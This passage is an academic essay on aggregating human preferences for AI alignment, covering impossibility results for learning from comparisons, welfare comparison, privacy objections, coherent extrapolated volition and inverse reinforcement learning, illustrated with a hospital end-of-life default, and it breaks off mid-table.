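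Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights as the natural choice because unequal weights count some people more than others. They acknowledge that a policymaker might want unequal weights, for example to help disadvantaged people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies unequal weights at an earlier stage. Its method can collect only a limited number of human answers, and it collects more of them from a chosen group and from people whose preferences the system predicts badly. This requires a profile of each person.

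The second result is that no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons how options rank by average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this for people who always pick the option they score higher. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry. Populations A and B are an example, because any method that is right about one must be wrong about the other.

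Linked answers allow a partial repair. If d is a person's score difference between two options and d̄ is the average of d, then approximately:

average of σ(d) = σ(d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) × variance of d

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Standard fitting keeps only the first term, as if everyone had the same scores. Shirali and colleagues add the second term, which they call a first-order correction, and estimate the variance from pairs of answers by the same person. The estimate starts from the share of people who pick an option both times, minus the square of the option's overall share. This difference is 0 for A and 0.374 − 0.267 = 0.107 for B. In a small simulated environment with three types of user, the correction brought the system's choices closer to the best available ones.

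The correction is only an approximation, and two answers per person don't always settle the question. Take a third population, C, in which half the people have a difference of +1.69 and half have −1.45. It produces the same 51.7% for comfort as B, and the same 37.4% who pick comfort both times, but its average is +0.12, so comfort is the better default. A third answer from each person would distinguish B from C, since about 27% of people in B would pick comfort all three times, compared with about 30% in C. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of types under certain assumptions about its structure. Without such assumptions, the region may need longer records of each person's answers, which are also easier to trace back to that person.

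Shirali and colleagues then ask what a system could do with very rich data, in which a representative of every type answers every question. They focus on direct methods, which train a chatbot on people's comparisons without first building a reward model. They want a method to be consistent (it reaches the right answer given enough data) and sample-efficient (it doesn't waste data).

Shirali and colleagues found a consistent direct method, but it uses only the questions on which all types agree. This works because the odds that everyone picks x rather than everyone picking y are e raised to the sum of their score differences, so unanimous answers point towards the option with the higher average score. The method also wastes a lot of data. Suppose the hospital region convenes panels of ten, with seven people from B's majority and three from its minority. Only about one panel in 10,000 would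 be unanimous, though nearly all of those would correctly choose prolonging life. The researchers also proved that, with more than three types, every consistent direct method of this kind must discard the answers on which people disagree.

To be both consistent and sample-efficient, a system has to train a separate reward model for each type of person and then average the models' scores. This takes more computing and storage, and the system has to know which type each person belongs to. But a type can include thousands of people, so the system doesn't need a model for each person. If a population falls into a few groups, as Sorensen and colleagues found for judgements of toxicity, a few models are enough.

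The practical gains from training on unanimous answers may be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot conversations to simulate three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous answers matched it on 93.9%. The second model also had an advantage that a real project wouldn't have, because the researchers could keep sampling simulated answers until all three types agreed.

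All these impossibility results apply to comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that fitting a model to numerical ratings recovers the average score, even with hidden context. If everyone in B reported their score difference as a number, the reports would average −0.5, and nobody would need to know who sent which. The third premise is therefore too strong if the aim is only to find a population's average. But anonymous ratings work only if people use the scale the same way and report honestly. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources of extra information, such as asking people to pick the best of three options or timing their answers.

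### How much welfare is lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapts a concept from voting theory, called distortion, to measure how much welfare is lost by relying on comparisons. Distortion is the highest average welfare that any system could achieve, divided by the average welfare that a given method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 would mean no loss.

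They measure each person's welfare from 0 to 1 and assume that a person picks one option over another with probability σ(β × difference in welfare), where σ is the logistic function. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the option that is better for them. At β = 5, someone whose welfare would be 1 under one option and 0 under the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Population B fits this scheme. Suppose comfort is worth 0.2 to the majority and nothing to the minority, while prolonging life is worth 0.8 to the minority and nothing to the majority. With β at 5, these values give the score differences of +1 and −4 used earlier. Average welfare is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for comfort and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for prolonging life. A pooled model chooses comfort, although prolonging life is the best option and would give the population 1.7 times as much welfare.

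Worse cases exist. If each person gives one comparison, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so even the best method could leave some population with only 40% of the welfare it might have had. The bound falls towards 1 as β approaches 0, so indecisive people are easier to serve well, because how often they pick an option indicates how much they prefer it. People who always pick their favourite make the same choices whether their preference is slight or strong.

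Standard training does worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least roughly β when people are decisive, and it can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as developers normally do. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. It does about as well as any method can in the worst case, but it too would recommend comfort for both A and B, because comfort wins 51.7% of the comparisons in each. These bounds describe the worst possible population, and Gölz and colleagues don't establish how close real populations come to it.

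### Model each person first, then combine

A system can instead learn a model of each person first and then combine the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. The dataset had about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, an average of 14 per person.

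Their system describes each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their ages. It learns from each person's comparisons how much weight they give each feature, then averages everyone's weights into one summary model. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how the population would rank the outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner. The researchers proved that, for the kind of summary model they use, common voting rules, including Borda's, all accept the outcome with the highest summary score, so the choice of rule hardly matters at that stage.

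This approach could recover population B's average of −0.5 and choose to prolong life, if each person gave enough answers for the system to estimate their weights well. Training requires linked data, but the car uses only the averages, so the developers could in principle delete the individual models after computing them.

Averaging people's weights can also give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this in a simplified population of a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length and average the arrows. The minority's share of the disputed cases equals the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between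 the two groups' arrows. A 30% minority therefore wins about 26% of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles, and about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart.

Both groups can also gain by exaggerating. Whenever the exaggeration settles into a stable pattern, with each group sticking to one report, the majority wins every disputed case. Under Borda's rule, too, voters can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. The fixed length of the arrows also removes any difference in how strongly the groups feel, which in population B would erase the information the region needs to find the average.

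In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) keeps each person's reward model separate instead of merging them. Her system builds each model from a few shared components and selects some of the models as a jury. Each juror ranks the candidate answers, and an explicit voting rule picks one. No voting rule has every desirable property, but people can inspect and debate a rule that the designers have chosen openly, which is hard to do with a Borda count implicit in a training formula. But the system has to keep a model of every juror for as long as it runs.

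### When one policy for everyone is right

Fitting one model to everyone's answers can go wrong even where a universal policy is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues accept that such a policy may be better when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a patient who would like to hear that a herbal supplement shrinks tumours should get the same facts as one who wouldn't, and the safe dose of morphine shouldn't depend on what raters prefer.

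For questions like these, neither the average score nor the Borda count is the right target. If 52% of raters prefer a comforting falsehood, the system should still tell the truth. Developers can get the right answer from medical evidence without collecting anyone's preferences. The reply therefore answers the privacy objection for a large class of questions, at least where people agree on who counts as an authority.

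No medical fact settles the choice between comfort and longer life for a particular patient, but the region may still need a single default for people who have left no instructions. In population B, choosing by the average score would prolong the lives of the 70% who would mildly prefer comfort, while choosing by headcount would withhold treatment from the 30% who strongly want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such rules as a question for society that mathematics can't settle. Either default fails a large group of patients, and the region could avoid that only by finding out which group each patient belongs to.

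## Why would serving a whole population call for intrusive information?

To set a default by total welfare, the hospital region has to know which treatment each patient prefers and how strongly, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether anyone can know this, and political philosophers have asked whether a government should try to find out.

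### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

A ranking shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Choices between gambles also show how the gaps between options compare. Suppose a woman is indifferent between comfort care and a coin toss between an extra year at home and a painful death in intensive care. On her own scale, comfort care then lies halfway between those two outcomes. Her neighbour has a scale too, but their choices don't show how the two scales compare. A planner could double all the numbers on her scale without contradicting any of her choices, and she would then count twice as much in the total.

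The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of different people's happiness fall outside science, because no observation could settle a disagreement about them. In 1938 he retold a story in which a Brahmin hears the utilitarian case for counting everyone equally and replies that he has ten times an untouchable's capacity for happiness. Robbins sided with equality, but he considered it an ethical assumption and could not prove the Brahmin wrong. A hospital can adopt the same assumption without learning anything about its patients, but it would still have to find out how much difference the choice of treatment makes to each of them.

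John Harsanyi, another economist, thought people could do better than assume. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual welfare. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi believed that people find them by imagining themselves in someone else's place, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances, and that a better knowledge of psychology would make this more accurate. A good doctor probably does the same, but to imagine what a ventilator would mean to a retired miner, she has to know that he has bad lungs, and perhaps that he watched his father die on a ventilator. Harsanyi's answer to Robbins therefore requires personal detail of this kind, as we would expect if the objection to a single model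 is right.

The closer a decision is, the more detailed the information it requires. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rough comparisons are often enough. In his example, we can be confident that Nero's delight at the burning of Rome was worth less than the suffering of all the other Romans, even if we can't say exactly how his delight compares with any one Roman's suffering.

The same reasoning works for population B from the previous section, where 70% of people prefer comfort by 1 point and 30% prefer prolonging life by 4. Let k be the value of a minority point, measured in majority points. Prolonging life has the higher total when 0.3 × 4 × k exceeds 0.7, or when k is above about 0.58. Someone who thinks k could be anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half can still conclude that prolonging life is better. If the range runs from a half to two, the comparison is too rough to show which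 option is better, and the region would have to learn more about its patients or choose on other grounds.

Some conventions avoid comparing people's feelings, but they lose information. One scores each person's best option 1 and their worst 0. With only two treatments, this just counts heads, so comfort wins by 70 to 30 however strongly the minority feels. Economists often use money instead. For example, Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, add up what each person would pay, which they justify on the grounds that the losers could be compensated in cash. But nobody can compensate a patient who has died, and a rich patient could outbid a poor one who cares more.

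### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A planner who could weigh facts perfectly would still lack most of the facts. Friedrich Hayek made this argument in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, against economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. He held that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words. A night nurse may know that a patient turns to the wall when his brother visits, but she may not realise she knows it until someone suggests calling the brother.

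Hayek concluded that decisions belong with the people who have the relevant knowledge, and that prices can coordinate those decisions. He based this on the limits of what a planner could find out, not on privacy. But the difficulty of collecting that knowledge also protects people, because a planner can't misuse information it doesn't have. If technology removes the difficulty, it also removes that protection.

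Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI would remove much of it. AI turns tacit knowledge into data that can travel, for instance by learning an expert's habits from transcripts, and it lets a central office process far more information at once. To see what follows, they model a headquarters with several local managers. Each manager's knowledge is useful only in combination with a particular asset, such as a shop. If the knowledge can't leave the manager, the best arrangement is for the manager to own the shop, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to invest effort in it. If the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more when:

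λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of sites, and K is the number of sites headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. For ten similar clinics with α at 0.2, λ has to be about 2.5 before central control is certain to be better if headquarters can process only five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can process all ten.

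Some of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A company can centralise this kind of knowledge because customers reveal their demand for cookies every time they buy one. Knowledge of how a person wants to die is much harder to centralise. She dies only once, so there is no record of earlier deaths to learn from, and she may not know how much pain she is willing to bear until she feels it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that predictions work less well for highly idiosyncratic preferences, though they expect the gap to shrink as AI improves.

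They also mention that privacy law can prevent large central pools of data. In their model, though, the only things that count are output and the cost of effort, so privacy matters as a legal obstacle and never as something people lose. The model can show that central control would be more productive. It can't show that the people whose knowledge goes into it would be better off. (Hitzig's affiliation was OpenAI when Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented the work in September 2025, although the chapter is hardly an advertisement, since it warns that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.)

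### A value for every bundle

Even if people could put everything they know about their own preferences into words, and were willing to, they might have too much to say. Nisan and Segal studied how to distribute indivisible items among people so that the total value is as high as possible. This is hard because the value of an item can depend on what comes with it. A dying man may have little use for a night nurse without a hospital bed at home, or for the bed without the nurse, but with both he can stay out of hospital. We can't work out what he would give for the pair from what he would give for each one separately.

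A full description of his preferences therefore needs a value for every possible bundle. With m items there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles. Two items make 3 bundles, ten make 1,023, and 30 make 1,073,741,823. If he named one value every second without stopping, he would need about 34 years to get through the bundles for 30 items.

Nisan and Segal proved that even a clever series of questions cannot, in general, find the best division without all those values. Any procedure that always finds the best division must also find a list of prices at which each person would choose the bundle they are getting over every other bundle. This list proves that the division is the best one. When the items go to two people whose preferences could take any form in which more is never worse, every possible price list is the only one that works for some pair of preferences. The procedure must therefore be able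 to communicate every possible list, which takes at least as much communication as conveying one person's complete preferences. This is true even if everyone answers honestly.

Accepting a division that falls short of the best reduces how much people must communicate by less than one would expect. With two people, a planner can always secure at least half of the highest possible total value by giving everything to whoever values the whole lot more, because neither person's share in the best division can be worth more to them than the whole lot. But to guarantee more than half, the number of bits people must communicate grows exponentially with the number of items.

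People need to communicate much less when their preferences have a known structure. If the items are identical, each person needs to give only one value for each quantity, so 30 items require 30 numbers, and a close approximation takes far fewer. If the items are substitutes in a suitable sense, one price for each item is enough. The shared-structure models described earlier similarly assume that a few weights per person determine the score of every option. If this holds, they greatly reduce the communication needed.

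For privacy, the amount of information matters less than what it reveals. A telephone company could name a billion prices for combinations of radio licences without exposing anyone's private life, while a patient who answers one question about blood transfusions may disclose her religion. Nisan and Segal's model includes a condition called "privacy preservation", but it requires only that each person respond based on their own preferences and does not limit what the responses reveal.

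The bound applies to a system that tries to arrange many interacting parts of people's lives at once. Premise 1, that a system must know how outcomes rank for a population's members, understates what such a system needs. It would have to know how much people value an enormous number of combinations, most of which they have never thought about. The bound does not apply to the region's default, where there are two treatments and each person's strength of preference is a single number.

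### What makes information intrusive?

The fourth premise is that collecting or inferring information about individuals is intrusive. The case for this is strong when the information is thoughts a person has never shared. Tunick (2017), in *Brain Privacy and the Case of Cannibal Cop*, starts with Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer whose wife discovered that he had been chatting online about kidnapping, killing and eating women. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but a judge overturned the verdict because the evidence didn't show a real plan. Tunick then imagines that Valle had told nobody and that the police could scan officers' brains for such fantasies.

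Like Westin, Tunick treats privacy as a form of control, and he thinks Valle would have a legitimate interest in keeping those thoughts private however repellent they were. Their content matters at the next step, when we ask whether other interests outweigh Valle's. Tunick supposes that a fantasy has a 1% chance of leading to an act that would reduce society's welfare by 1,000 units. We would then weigh the expected harm of 10 units against the privacy interest.

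Under this test, reading any particular patient's mind has only a tiny benefit for the region's default, because one answer among 10,000 barely moves an average. The same answer could matter enormously for her own treatment, but then most of the benefit is hers, which is a good reason to let her decide whether it justifies the exposure.

A defender of the value model might reply that no human needs to see any of this. The region could run the system on sealed hardware, delete its working and release only a treatment. That would prevent gossip and blackmail. But on Tunick's account, taking the information without permission would probably still be a loss of privacy, because the patient had no say in who, or what, got access to her thoughts. Other philosophers have explained why state prying is wrong, and their reasons apply to a sealed system to different degrees.

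In 1998, Jonathan Wolff described a harm he called "shameful revelation". His example was unemployment benefits that go only to people who couldn't find work. When jobs are plentiful, a claimant has to show convincingly that nobody wants what he can do. Even if what he says is true and the payment is fair, he has had to prove his own failure to an official and to himself.

A sealed system removes the official, and if it also infers the facts without asking, the claimant never has to plead his case. But the system's actions can bring back some of the harm. Suppose the region sends a volunteer to sit with every patient whom the model predicts will die without visitors. When the volunteer arrives, the patient and everyone else on the ward can work out the prediction. If the system asks for the facts instead of inferring them, the patient has to admit them to herself, which Wolff considered part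 of the harm.

In 1999, Elizabeth Anderson objected to theories of equality under which the state compensates people for bad luck but not for bad choices. To apply them, the state has to decide whether each person's misfortune came from luck or choice. In one of her examples, a man took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. Before paying for his treatment, officials must judge whether he should have tried harder to resist smoking, given the stress of combat and pressure from the people around him. Anderson thought such judgements were intrusive and moralising.

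Sealing the file doesn't answer her, because she objects to the state's claim to judge the soldier at all. If the region gives him less care because a model scored his choices as weak, it has judged him in the same way, and he has nobody to argue with. Her objection has much less force against a system that finds out how much he values comfort and then provides it, because that system doesn't judge his choices.

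John Rawls proposed a way to compare people's positions without knowing their inner lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later papers, he compared people by their share of primary goods, which are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. People need these things whatever else they want. An inspector can check that a patient has access to a hospice without knowing what she believes about death. Rawls also held people responsible for their own aims, so someone with expensive tastes has no claim to a larger share.

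One of his reasons was that a standard of justice should be public, so that citizens can see whether their institutions meet it. A sealed system does worse by this test than an intrusive official. If the system reports that prolonging life was right because the minority's gain outweighed the majority's loss, nobody can check the claim without opening the records that the seal is meant to protect.

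So premise 4 is too broad. Someone can volunteer a preference to her own doctor without being shamed or judged, and a seal prevents some further harm. The premise is most convincing when a system takes thoughts that people haven't shared, or uses what it learns to rate how well they have lived.

### The most demanding case

Coherent extrapolated volition could involve taking thoughts people have not shared, on the largest possible scale. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

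His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is really in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B. All the system needs to know about Fred is that he wants the diamond. A later example requires it to know much more. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The system looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that his explanation is a rationalisation, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. It therefore leaves the killing out of his volition. This is surely better for both men, but the system has learned something that Fred conceals even from himself, whereas Valle knew about his own fantasies.

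Yudkowsky suggests that the system might start from a complete readout of each person's brain, or from an approximate model of their mind. In principle, it would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because it would be unfair to ignore people just for being powerless.

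In practice the system might need less information. Yudkowsky points out that it needs the volition of a population, which may be easier to predict than any one person's. His example of a useful result is being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. A random sample of about 2,700 people would give that precision for a population of any size, provided the system could extrapolate each of them correctly. He also speculates that very crude models built from very little information might be enough for emergency measures on which nearly everyone would agree. So even the most ambitious proposal doesn't strictly require a file on every person. Yudkowsky would like his own choices to play some part in the result, but he guesses that the method would work without them.

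A sample doesn't remove the problem of comparing people. Yudkowsky doesn't want a simple majority vote, and he says a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The system would need a common scale for strength, which Robbins thought science could not provide. Arbital describes a possible solution from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each person's volition gets a limited amount of influence to use on the issues that matter most to that person. Someone who cares a great deal about animals could use most of her influence to protect them. The system then has to compare her concern for animals only with her other concerns. Giving everyone the same amount of influence is an ethical assumption, much like the one Robbins made.

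Very few people would see any of this information. Yudkowsky thinks the system should probably not display its reasoning, and he considers having a single "last judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. In his design, if people's extrapolated wishes are that nobody should act on those wishes, the system replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down. He mentions that people might not want a machine to predict them. But the system can discover that objection only by predicting people, so it will already have modelled anyone who objects.

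Detailed models raise a separate moral problem, because a sufficiently accurate model of a person might have experiences of its own. If so, predicting how a patient would feel about dying on a ventilator might mean putting a simulated person through it and then deleting her. A system might also run many versions of each patient, so the number of people affected could exceed the population. People disagree about whether a computation can have experiences at all, and nobody has a reliable test for it.

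Yudkowsky admits he had no solution. He suggests that banning models that have experiences might limit how well the system could predict individuals but still let it predict a population. He also worries that such a ban could bias the results or prevent the system from getting started. If the concern about models having experiences is justified, it gives designers a reason unrelated to privacy to prefer crude models.

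The proposal is an extreme case, and even its supporters don't offer it as a plan for the near future. Yudkowsky called parts of his essay obsolete before he published it, and Arbital advises against trying anything like the proposal with a first advanced AI system.

### Aiming lower

A planner can avoid much of this by not trying to maximise welfare. It can secure people's rights, share out resources fairly, offer good options and let people choose. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligent system would set a few background rules and not manage the details of people's lives. Arbital's example is a system that stops people from being killed but lets them pick their own pizza toppings.

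Work on communication also gives this approach some support. Segal showed that, for a large class of collective decision rules, the way to verify an outcome that reveals the least information is to give each person a set of options and have them confirm that the outcome is the best one in their set. The planner learns what a patient chose but not why. However, finding the sets that lead to the best total can take as much communication as finding Nisan and Segal's prices. A planner who doesn't seek the best total can skip that search and set the options by a public rule, such as giving everyone the same hospice entitlement.

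The cost in welfare depends on how many people are able to choose. The previous section gave population B welfare scores of 0.2 for a majority patient who receives comfort care and 0.8 for a minority patient whose life is prolonged, with 0 for anyone who gets the other treatment. Suppose the region makes comfort the default, because a headcount favours it, and lets anyone sign a form asking for longer life. If 60% of the minority sign, the policies compare as follows:

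| Policy | What the region has to know | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort for everyone | How many people prefer comfort | 0.14 |
| Prolong life for everyone | How strongly people feel, on a common scale | 0.24 |
| Comfort, unless the patient has signed a form | How many people prefer comfort, and who has signed | 0.28 |
| Each patient's preferred treatment | What every patient prefers | 0.38 |

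The form does better than the best single default, and would do so whenever more than about 42% of the minority sign it, even though the region never measures how strongly anyone feels. People with the most at stake have the strongest reason to sign, so signatures give some information about strength of preference. Only 18% of the population has to disclose anything, and each of them discloses a single choice.

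The remaining loss of about 0.10 falls entirely on the 40% of the minority who didn't sign. Some of them may not have cared enough, but others may never have heard of the form, been unable to read it, or fallen ill at 30 before they thought of signing it. They all get the same 0.8 in the calculation, and a planner that only offers options can't tell them apart.

Equal resources can also leave people with very unequal lives. Sen made this objection to Rawls in a 1979 lecture, using the example of disability. Suppose two dying patients want to stay at home, and one needs 4 hours of care a day while the other needs 16. If the region gives each 10 hours, one has 6 hours to spare and the other ends up in hospital. A planner who knew their needs could have kept both at home with the same 20 hours.

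Anderson proposes guaranteeing everyone the abilities they need to live as an equal citizen, which can mean giving some people more resources than others. The region would then need to know about the second patient's body, but not about her beliefs or how much she enjoys life. A nurse can assess how many hours of care she needs, and the patient can see the assessment and dispute it. The region would still be collecting personal information, and Wolff's concern about demeaning questions still applies, but it would need far less than Harsanyi's comparison or a readout of her brain would require.

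Some decisions can't be left to individuals. The region has to decide how much of its budget to spend on hospices and on intensive care, because a patient can't choose a bed that nobody has paid for. To decide by total welfare, the region again needs to know how strongly people hold their preferences, which anonymous comparisons can't reliably show. It could instead use a public rule, for example that every patient must be able to get either treatment within a day. Such a rule will sometimes leave beds empty that a better-informed planner would have used.

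A planner that leaves people to choose also lets them make mistakes. It can tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but it doesn't switch the boxes if he still insists on A. Most people would accept the risk of mistakes for the right to run their own lives. Premise 1 is therefore true of a system that aims for the highest total welfare, but much weaker for one that aims to give people fair options. Offering options doesn't help a patient who can no longer speak and never signed anything, however. To treat her as she would have wished, the region would need other evidence of what she valued.

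## Can values be read from what people do?

A patient who can no longer speak and never signed a form stating her wishes has still left evidence of her values in how she lived. Perhaps she nursed her husband at home until he died, gave money to a church, and twice cancelled a heart operation. If a system could work out her values from behaviour like this, nobody would need to ask her, but the system would need a record of what she did.

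### One model for each person

The best-known proposal for learning from behaviour is Stuart Russell's. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Under these principles, a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell relies on the uncertainty for safety, because a machine that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

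In a reply that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and he rejects the idea of giving them a single set of human values. In principle, there could be billions of separate models, one for everyone on Earth. Russell says this is "not too much to ask", given that Facebook already maintains more than two billion individual profiles.

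In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell suggests that a machine could start with a general picture of human preferences, formed by reading books, including novels, and then refine it for each person it deals with. It might learn that a man is vegan and voted for Donald Trump, and try to reconcile the two. When a decision affects many people, the simplest version of the scheme adds up everyone's utilities.

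Russell mentions Facebook to show that the plan is feasible, but the comparison would alarm anyone worried about privacy. He lists several open problems in his essay, including how to weigh different people's interests and what to do when preferences change, but he doesn't mention privacy. When he writes that a machine should be "minimally invasive", he means that it should avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. Russell accepts the objection's second and third premises, that people differ and that machines must learn about them one by one, but he doesn't answer the fourth, that such learning is intrusive.

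### From choices to preferences

Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference. Under this theory, if a woman could have gone to a hospice but chose to stay at home, she prefers home. This inference works only if her choices are consistent. In Carroll's podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gives the example of someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. They would pay to swap three times and end up with the pizza they started with.

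John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices obey a few rules of this kind acts as if they were maximising a utility function. The theorem describes a pattern in what people do, not what goes on in their heads. Russell points out, for example, that a person's eyelid closes when a finger comes near, without any weighing of pros and cons.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to behaviour over time. Suppose a man has failing lungs. Three times in one winter his doctor offers him a hospital stay that would probably lengthen his life, and three times he stays at home. A system could reason as follows:

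1. It sets out what he could have done and what each action leads to. Here, staying at home means more comfort, and going to hospital means a longer life.
2. It lists possible reward functions. With the scores and weights used earlier for comfort and length of life, home is worth 0.36 more to him than hospital if he puts comfort first, and 0.36 less if he puts length of life first.
3. It assumes some link between what he wants and what he does. The usual assumption, known as noisy rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × reward). With β at 5, he picks the better option for himself about 86% of the time.
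4. It updates its beliefs. If both sets of weights were equally likely at the start, the first refusal raises the probability that he puts comfort first to 86%, and the third raises it to 99.5%.
5. It uses the result to predict a choice it has never seen him make, such as whether he would accept a ventilator.

In a fuller version, the system assigns a reward to every situation along the way, so it can infer that a patient who agrees to a painful operation wants the months at home that follow, not the pain.

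The first algorithms assumed that people act optimally, and searched for rewards under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers later switched to noisy rationality because it fits human data better. However, it treats mistakes as random, while many human mistakes are systematic.

### What a refusal cannot show

Suppose the man's brother died in hospital and he has been terrified of hospitals ever since. He wants to live as long as possible, but he panics and refuses each time the doctor offers him a bed, so the system in the example would assign a 99.5% probability to the wrong answer.

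This problem is deeper than a badly chosen formula, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function R, which records what the person wants. The other is a "planner" p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that results, π = p(R). Many pairs produce the same behaviour:

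| What the man wants | How he turns it into a choice | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort more than length of life | He picks what suits him | Refuses hospital |
| Length of life more than comfort | Fear makes him pick the opposite | Refuses hospital |
| Neither in particular | He refuses hospital out of habit | Refuses hospital |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function if we can freely choose the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. This is because we can always pick a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching for longer would not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

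Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that it doesn't work. If we start with the correct account of the man and reverse both his wants and the way he acts on them, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour. It is also hardly any longer, because the change adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

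The simplest explanations of what the man does are useless. One is that he always wants whatever he is doing and does it perfectly. An account that a psychologist would accept is probably much longer, because it has to specify his errors in detail. For example, people who have just thought about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, let it affect how much they offer to pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's values and errors would have to include that difference.

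The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that are reasonable in a certain sense. They also accept that inverse reinforcement learning does well on many narrow tasks. People regularly judge each other's motives and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

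The result undermines one argument for surveillance. A hospital region that recorded everything its patients ever did would take away their privacy and still couldn't tell what any of them wanted without also making assumptions.

### Why better inference means wider observation

With some assumptions in place, more facts about a person do help. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell gives the example of someone who presses the buttons on a cash machine and takes the money. We assume he is making a withdrawal. Then he steps back and does it again, so perhaps he is trying to get around the daily limit. Then we notice a camera crew and realise he is an actor. We had to look at what was going on around him to learn this, not just watch his hands more closely.

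In the same way, a doctor who wanted to understand the man's refusals would ask what else was going on in his life. He may have thought the stay would last months when it would have lasted four days. His wife may have died that week, or he may have been depressed, or had nobody to look after his dog. Knowing about his beliefs, circumstances and moods would help the doctor separate what the man wants from the ways his choices fall short of it, but he might mind revealing some of these facts more than he minds anyone knowing that he turned down a hospital bed.

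Suppose half of all patients are afraid of hospitals, whatever their values. Patients who put comfort first refuse 86% of the time whether or not they are afraid. Patients who put length of life first refuse 14% of the time if they are calm, but 86% of the time if they are afraid. What the system can conclude from a refusal then depends on what it knows about fear:

| What the system knows | Probability that he puts comfort first, after one refusal | After three refusals |
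|---|---|---|
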